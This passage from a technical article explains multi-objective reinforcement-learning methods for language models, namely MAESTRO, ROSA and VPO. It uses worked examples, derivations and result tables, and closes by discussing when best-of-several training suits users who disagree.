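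Lee and colleagues address that problem with MAESTRO. Each training prompt begins with an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and the model trains on the sum of rewards with those weights. After each batch, an adversary shifts the distribution from which the weights are drawn towards those for which the model's weighted reward is low, so the model trains more on the cases it handles worst.

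The table compares methods for training Llama-2-7B on BeaverTails, a set of questions that includes many harmful requests, with rewards for harmlessness and helpfulness. Rewards-in-Context states target scores in the prompt and uses supervised training. Panacea puts the reward weights into the model's layers and draws them from a fixed distribution. Lee and colleagues tested eleven settings of the reward weights and computed the weighted reward under each.

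| Method | GPU hours | Mean weighted reward | Lowest weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 18.5 | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| Bone Soups | at least 18.8 | 1.12 | 0.41 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 20.1 | 0.83 | 0.02 |
| Panacea | 20.4 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| MAESTRO | 9.0 | 1.32 | 0.76 |

MAESTRO saves time over soups because soups need two training runs, each taking about nine hours. Training a separate policy for each of the eleven settings took 102 hours, yet Lee and colleagues report that MAESTRO matched or beat those policies. No shared model can beat eleven policies that have each reached the optimum for their own weights, so the separate policies must have stopped short of those optima or incurred a smaller KL penalty. As on IFEval, the theoretical optimum is a poor predictor of where a training run ends.

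On summarisation, however, MAESTRO's mean weighted reward was 0.60, behind Panacea at 0.67 and Bone Soups at 0.65. The two summarisation rewards were almost independent, so there was little trade-off to learn. On the harmlessness task, the top methods kept their order when Lee and colleagues rescored the answers with reward models that none of the methods had used in training.

It is less clear how much the adversary contributes. When Lee and colleagues replaced it with fixed distributions of weights, the best distribution for the harmlessness and helpfulness pair was the worst for the humour and helpfulness pair. MAESTRO did at least as well as every fixed distribution on both pairs, but its advantage on harmlessness and helpfulness was modest.

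The adversary also chooses weights that give low rewards, but a low reward does not always mean the model could do better. With quadratic rewards on the interval, even a perfect policy earns only $-w(1-w)$ at weight $w$, which is lowest at $w=1/2$. The adversary would therefore keep choosing equal weights after the model had nothing left to learn there. It would do the same with linear rewards, which cancel at equal weights, so the extra training would teach the model nothing about length. Comparing each reward with the best achievable at the same weights would avoid this, but developers would first have to know what that best reward is.

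A user who can set the weights still doesn't directly control the answer, because the result also depends on the shapes of the reward functions, which the user never sees. If someone asks for 60% long and 40% short, quadratic rewards produce a compromise length of 0.6. Linear rewards produce an average length of 0.95 at $\beta=0.01$, which is close to the longest possible answer.

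## Training for a set of answers instead of one

Two exactly opposite rewards cancel at equal weights, as the linear rewards on the interval did. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this case in their paper on reward uncertainty, using a small transformer that reads three integers and writes five more. The reward $r_1$ is 1 if all five have the same parity (odd or even) as the last integer in the prompt, −1 if all five have the opposite parity, and 0 if the five include both odd and even integers. The reward $r_2$ is $-r_1$.

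If the prompt ends in 7, a list of five odd integers scores 1 and −1 on the two rewards, a list of five even integers scores −1 and 1, and a mixed list scores 0 and 0. The average is always zero. A model that picks parities at random writes a mixed list 15 times in 16, and training on the average reward does not push it to change.

Ordinary policy gradient training on the average reward did not change the model's performance. Multiplying the reward by a diversity bonus didn't help, because the reward was zero to begin with. When GX-Chen and colleagues trained the same model with their own objective, about half of its answers satisfied each side, and drawing more answers produced both kinds.

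### Scoring a set by its best member

They call the objective ROSA, for Randomized Objectives, Set Actions. To compute it, draw a reward function $R$ at random from a distribution $\rho$, draw $n$ outputs from the policy, and score the whole set by its best member under $R$:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\rho}\,\mathbb{E}_{Y_1,\dots,Y_n\sim\pi}\Big[\max_{1\le i\le n}R(Y_i)\Big].$$

With two rewards, the weight $w$ becomes the probability of drawing $r_2$. At $n=1$ the objective is the usual weighted sum. The table shows how the objective changes at $n=2$, for equal weights and a prompt that ends in an odd number.

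| The two outputs | Best under $r_1$ | Best under $r_2$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both mixed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One all odd, one mixed | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both all odd | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| One all odd, one all even | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the policy writes an all-odd list with probability $p$ and an all-even list with probability $q$, its expected score is $p+q-p^2-q^2$. The score is highest when both probabilities are 1/2, so the policy stops writing mixed lists and writes all-odd and all-even lists equally often.

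Taking the best of several outputs has this effect only if we keep the rewards separate. If we average them first, the parity rewards still cancel, however many outputs we draw. On the quadratic interval, the averaged reward has a single peak at $w$, so the best policy for any $n$ puts every output there. *Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) studies a reward of the same shape, $-a^2$, and finds that training for the best of several draws first widens the policy and then narrows it to the single best output.

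The same objective appeared earlier in work on exploration, where an agent tries varied actions to learn which ones earn a reward. In *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying*, Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026) develop an idea that some of them proposed in a 2022 preprint. In their simplest example, only one of two options gives a reward, and one option has a 75% chance of being the right one while the other has 25%. An agent with one try should always pick the likelier option. With two tries drawn from the same fixed policy, the best policy picks it 75% of the time, and with three tries, 63%. Nishimori and colleagues expect the variety to fade as the agent learns which option gives the reward, whereas GX-Chen and colleagues want to keep it because they regard the disagreement between reward functions as a lasting feature of the task.

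### How the gradient assigns credit

Training starts by drawing $n$ outputs for a prompt and scoring each of them under each sampled reward function. For reward function $R_k$, output $Y_i$ then receives the credit

$$A_i^{(k)}=\max_{j}R_k(Y_j)-\max_{j\neq i}R_k(Y_j).$$

This is how much the set's score would fall if we removed $Y_i$. It equals $Y_i$'s lead over the runner-up if $Y_i$ is the only best output under $R_k$, and zero otherwise. The update multiplies the gradient of each output's log-probability by that output's average credit over the reward functions, then sums the results over all $n$ outputs.

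Suppose a sample in the parity task contains one all-odd list, one all-even list and one mixed list. The all-odd list leads the mixed one by 1 under $r_1$, and the all-even list leads it by 1 under $r_2$. The average credit is 0.5 for each of the two leading lists and 0 for the mixed one. If another all-odd list replaces the mixed one, the two all-odd lists tie under $r_1$ and receive no credit, while the all-even list leads by 2 under $r_2$ and receives an average credit of 1. The update therefore favours the kind of answer that is scarcer in the sample.

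The subtracted maximum depends only on the other outputs, which the policy draws independently of $Y_i$, so subtracting it keeps the gradient estimate unbiased. It also reduces the noise.

With the maximum, credit becomes rare as the policy improves, because two good outputs in the same set cancel each other's credit. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore also test a softmax version, which replaces the maximum with a weighted average that favours higher rewards. This average lies between the maximum and the plain mean, and using the plain mean would bring back ordinary training on the weighted sum.

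### How the policy divides its outputs

The main theorems assume *one-hot* rewards. Each reward function gives 1 to exactly one output and 0 to all others, and no two functions reward the same one, so no compromise output exists.

Suppose there are $m$ such reward functions with equal probabilities, and the policy produces the output that function $i$ wants with probability $p_i$. A set of $n$ draws misses that output with probability $(1-p_i)^n$, so the objective is

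$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m\big(1-(1-p_i)^n\big).$$

For $n\ge2$, each increase in $p_i$ adds less than the one before, because the set is already more likely to contain the output. Moving probability from a common output to a rarer one therefore always helps, and the unique optimum gives each output probability $1/m$. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that the same even split is optimal for any set score that rises with each additional successful output, but by less each time.

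The optimal split is the same for every $n\ge2$, but training speed depends on $n$. If $n$ is much larger than $m$, almost every set contains an output that each reward function scores highly, so uneven policies score nearly as well as even ones. The paper suggests keeping $n$ below $2m$, though the parity experiment worked with 16 draws and only two reward functions.

GX-Chen and colleagues also derive the optimal shares for unequal probabilities $\alpha_1\ge\alpha_2\ge\dots$. Write $c_i=\alpha_i^{-1/(n-1)}$, which is larger for the less likely reward functions. The shares are then

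$$p_i=1-(k-1)\,\frac{c_i}{c_1+\dots+c_k},$$

where $k$ is the largest number of functions for which all the shares are positive. For two functions this simplifies to $p_1/p_2=(\alpha_1/\alpha_2)^{1/(n-1)}$. The table shows the optimal shares for two groups with weights of 60 and 40, and for three groups with weights of 60, 30 and 10.

| Draws | 60 / 40 | 60 / 30 / 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% / 0% |
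| 2 | 60% / 40% | 67% / 33% / 0% |
| 3 | 55% / 45% | 59% / 41% / 0% |
| 4 | 53% / 47% | 51% / 38% / 11% |
| 8 | 51% / 49% | 41% / 35% / 24% |

With two groups and two draws, each group's share matches its weight exactly. With three groups, the shares don't match the weights, and the smallest group gets nothing until there are four draws. As the number of draws $n$ grows, every group's share approaches the same value regardless of its weight. Developers who want proportional shares therefore can't choose $n$ for speed alone.

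An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues illustrates the formula when rewards are only roughly one-hot. They defined six reward functions on an interval, each a narrow Gaussian bump whose position depended on the prompt, with weights of 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Ordinary training with a small entropy bonus settled on the peaks with the most weight. A larger bonus kept more peaks but also put probability on outputs that no reward function scored highly. ROSA covered all the peaks, and they describe its shares as proportional to the weights. For sets of eight, as in the experiment, the formula gives peaks with weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 shares of about 25%, 20% and 12% each where all six peaks are far apart, which is close to proportional.

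### Several draws on the quadratic interval

Quadratic rewards are not one-hot, since an output near the preferred end is nearly as good as the end itself. Suppose the two sides have equal weights and the policy writes an answer of length $a$ or $1-a$ with equal chance, where $a$ is at most 1/2. The side that wants short answers gets $a$ unless all $n$ draws come out long, which happens with probability $2^{-n}$. Its expected loss is

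$$(1-2^{-n})\,a^2+2^{-n}(1-a)^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $a=2^{-n}$, and substituting this back gives a loss of $2^{-n}(1-2^{-n})$. The other side has the same loss by symmetry. The last column shows each side's loss from only one draw from the same policy.

| Draws in training | Best $a$ | Loss, best of $n$ | Loss, one draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.3125 |
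| 3 | 0.125 | 0.109 | 0.391 |

The compromise is optimal for one draw. With two draws, always answering 1/2 still gives each side a loss of 0.25, because the second draw repeats the first. A policy that picks 1/4 or 3/4 with equal probability on each draw reduces that loss to 0.1875. The two losses in each row add up to 0.5, so compared with the compromise, any reduction in loss for a reader with $n$ draws is matched by an equal increase for a reader with one draw.

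A policy that can use the whole interval does better still. Let $F(y)$ be the share of outputs shorter than $y$. All $n$ draws are longer than $y$ with probability $(1-F)^n$ and shorter with probability $F^n$, so the two sides' expected losses add up to

$$\int_0^1 2\Big[y\,(1-F(y))^n+(1-y)\,F(y)^n\Big]dy.$$

We can minimise the bracket separately at each $y$. For $n=2$ the minimum is at $F(y)=y$, which is the uniform distribution, and each side's expected loss is 1/6. If developers start from a uniform reference policy and train for the best of two draws, the optimum is the policy they started with. For three draws, the best policy concentrates towards both ends, and each side's expected loss is about 0.089. Variety reduces the loss because each side can use the output that suits it and ignore the rest, even though no term in the objective rewards variety directly.

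### Answer lengths and noisy judges

To test ROSA on language, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset. They used four equally likely reward functions, each giving 1 to correct answers within its own length range: up to 400 characters, 400 to 1,600, 1,600 to 4,000, and 4,000 to 40,000. They sampled eight answers per problem during training and used a KL penalty of strength 0.001.

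The sum of these four rewards is 1 for any correct answer, whatever its length. The model trained on the sum wrote mostly answers in the 400 to 1,600 range. The ROSA model wrote answers in all four ranges and solved as many problems overall.

The published examples suggest that length was easier to learn than the detail it was supposed to bring. Asked to evaluate $(1+2i)6-3i$, the ROSA model gave one answer of 196 characters and another of 4,245. The longer one reaches the result at the start, then repeats the calculation several times and keeps returning to what imaginary numbers are for. It satisfies the reward function for long answers, but a student who wanted a fuller explanation would get little from it.

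In the noisy-judge experiment, each problem had eight judges, each of which gave 1 to answers that matched its own target. Six, three or just one of the eight had the right target, depending on the setup, and the model wasn't told which. ROSA handled this noise better than ordinary training and two cautious methods of combining the judges. Models trained with noisy judges also solved more problems from AIME 2025, a competition for school students, when given several attempts.

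The cautious methods were weak baselines. One used the lowest of the eight scores, which is 0 for a correct answer if even one judge has the wrong target. The other used the average score minus the standard deviation. If a share $s$ of the judges accepts an answer, this equals $s-\sqrt{s(1-s)}$, which is negative when $s$ is between 0 and one half. If three of the eight judges are correct, the correct answer scores −0.11 and an answer that no judge accepts scores 0, so training on this score would push the model away from the correct answer.

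ROSA's advantage over ordinary training is harder to explain. Suppose three judges reward the right answer and the other five each reward a different wrong answer. The right answer then has the highest average score, so ordinary training's optimum is to always give that answer. At ROSA's optimum, according to the formula for one-hot rewards with sets of eight, only 27% of outputs are right. ROSA's advantage in the experiment must therefore depend on how training departs from these optima. Perhaps the judges' errors follow no pattern, so the model can't learn to predict them on new problems and neither method gets near its optimum.

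### Several answers in one response

*Vector Policy Optimization* (Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues, May 2026), published shortly before the ROSA paper, describes a closely related method called VPO. It also scores a set of answers by its best member under random rewards, but the model writes the whole set in a single response, one answer after another (three in the experiments). VPO scores every answer on each reward, draws 100 random weightings of the rewards, finds the best answer under each weighting, and averages the scores of those best answers.

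GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this objective is a special case of theirs, where each random reward function is a weighted sum with random weights. In practice, ROSA draws its answers independently, so they can duplicate each other by chance, while with VPO the model has its earlier answers in context when it writes the next one. On the interval, two independent draws leave each side with an expected loss of at least 1/6, but a model that writes two answers together can give one of length 0 and one of length 1, so neither side loses anything. ROSA's advantage is that it can credit each answer separately, while VPO gives the whole response one score.

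Because VPO draws weights from the whole range, it also rewards answers between the extremes. For quadratic rewards and uniformly random weights, the best single answer is the compromise, 1/2. The best pair is 1/4 and 3/4, and the best three are 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, which include the compromise again.

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove that an optimal set consists of distinct answers as long as it is no larger than the number of *supported* answers, those that are the unique best choice for some weights. If the set is large enough, it contains every supported answer. Some Pareto-optimal answers are unsupported and may be left out, as they are with a fixed weighted sum. The expected score is linear in the probabilities of whole sets, so a policy that always writes the same optimal set is optimal. The policy can therefore still collapse to a single response, but that response contains a variety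 of answers.

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues use VPO to get high scores under one known set of weights, in systems that generate many answers and keep the best, rather than to serve people who disagree. They tested it on four tasks. In one, a maze, the model earns rewards for reaching the exit, collecting gold, collecting diamonds and avoiding lava, but no permitted route reaches both the gold corner and the diamond corner. The table gives the average score of the best of 30 answers under the fixed weights. GRPO trains on the weighted sum, and Max@k trains independent draws for the best score under the same weights.

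| Task | Untrained | GRPO | Max@k | VPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.714 | 0.432 | 0.577 | 0.593 |
| MuSiQue (multi-step reading questions) | 0.423 | 0.728 | 0.802 | 0.832 |
| EUREQA (chains of hidden entities) | 0.153 | 0.236 | 0.237 | 0.279 |
| ToolRL (calls to software tools) | 0.123 | 0.925 | 0.954 | 0.952 |

VPO beats GRPO on all four tasks, but its lead over Max@k is small, and it is slightly behind Max@k on ToolRL. With 30 tries in the maze, the untrained model does better than every trained one. Training made the typical route better but removed routes that a search could have used. After GRPO, the 30 routes had nearly identical rewards.

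Random weights alone didn't produce variety. Training single answers on random weights gave a best-of-30 score of 0.728 on MuSiQue, the same as with fixed weights. This fits the theory, because with one draw, only the average weights matter. On the maze task, a policy that took the weights as input ignored them and also collapsed.

Writing several answers in one response wasn't enough either. Multi-RLVR does this with fixed weights and reached only 0.633 on MuSiQue. But it also rewards the sum of the answers' scores instead of the best score, so it differs from VPO in two ways. Rewarding the best of the three answers under fixed weights would show how much VPO's random weights contribute.

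VPO preserved most of the variety in the untrained model's answers. Among 30 answers to a MuSiQue question, the untrained model gave an average of 4.0 with different reward scores, but only 0.9 of these earned at least half the maximum score. The model trained with GRPO gave 1.3 distinct answers, of which 1.1 reached that threshold. The model trained with VPO gave 3.3, of which 2.4 reached it.

VPO helps little when the rewards agree. On UltraFeedback, a set of general chat prompts, the five rewards were so strongly correlated that they were almost a single reward. VPO's best of 50 answers scored 0.776, compared with 0.779 for GRPO.

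### Who supplies the rewards, and who chooses

Both methods need separate reward functions. GX-Chen and colleagues acknowledge that ROSA requires more information than a single reward, and the choice of functions determines the result. In the length experiment, the researchers defined four ranges and gave them equal weight. If they had merged the two longest, the optimal share of answers above 1,600 characters would have dropped from a half to a third. A pairwise-calibrated set of reward functions could supply weights based on people's votes.

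The scales of the rewards matter too. Tripling one of two equally weighted one-hot rewards is equivalent to tripling its weight, so with two draws the share of the answer it favours rises from 50% to 75%. Adding a constant to a reward has no effect, because it raises the best score in every set by the same amount. ROSA therefore requires the rewards to share a common unit, as the weighted sum does, but not a common zero, which maximin also requires.

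This training also benefits only users who can draw again or choose from several answers. In the parity task, a policy that divides its answers evenly has an expected reward of zero under both $r_1$ and $r_2$, the same as a model that picks parities at random. A user who sees one answer usually gets a mixed list with a reward of 0 before training, and a list with a reward of 1 or −1, with equal chance, afterwards.

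VPO's results show the same drawback. On MuSiQue, a single answer from the VPO model scored about 0.66 on average, compared with 0.735 for GRPO. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, GRPO solved more problems on the first attempt, but VPO overtook it as the number of attempts grew. A program can pick the best coding attempt by running the tests, but a user has to read several versions of a letter or an explanation to choose one. A product that shows only one version will sometimes show the one meant for someone else.

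Even when several answers are offered, the objective is appropriate only if each side can take its favourite without affecting the other. If both sides want the same concert ticket, for example, drawing two answers still leaves only one ticket. The objective is also inappropriate when the rewards are requirements that every answer has to meet. In the earlier example with three outputs, refusing scored 1 for harmlessness and 0 for helpfulness, complying in full scored 0 and 1, and the milder alternative scored 0.7 on both. Training for the best of two draws at equal weights gives the milder answer a probability of only 40%, and refusal and full compliance 30% each. The set scores well because it usually contains something harmless and something helpful, but the model would comply in full with 30% of the harmful requests.
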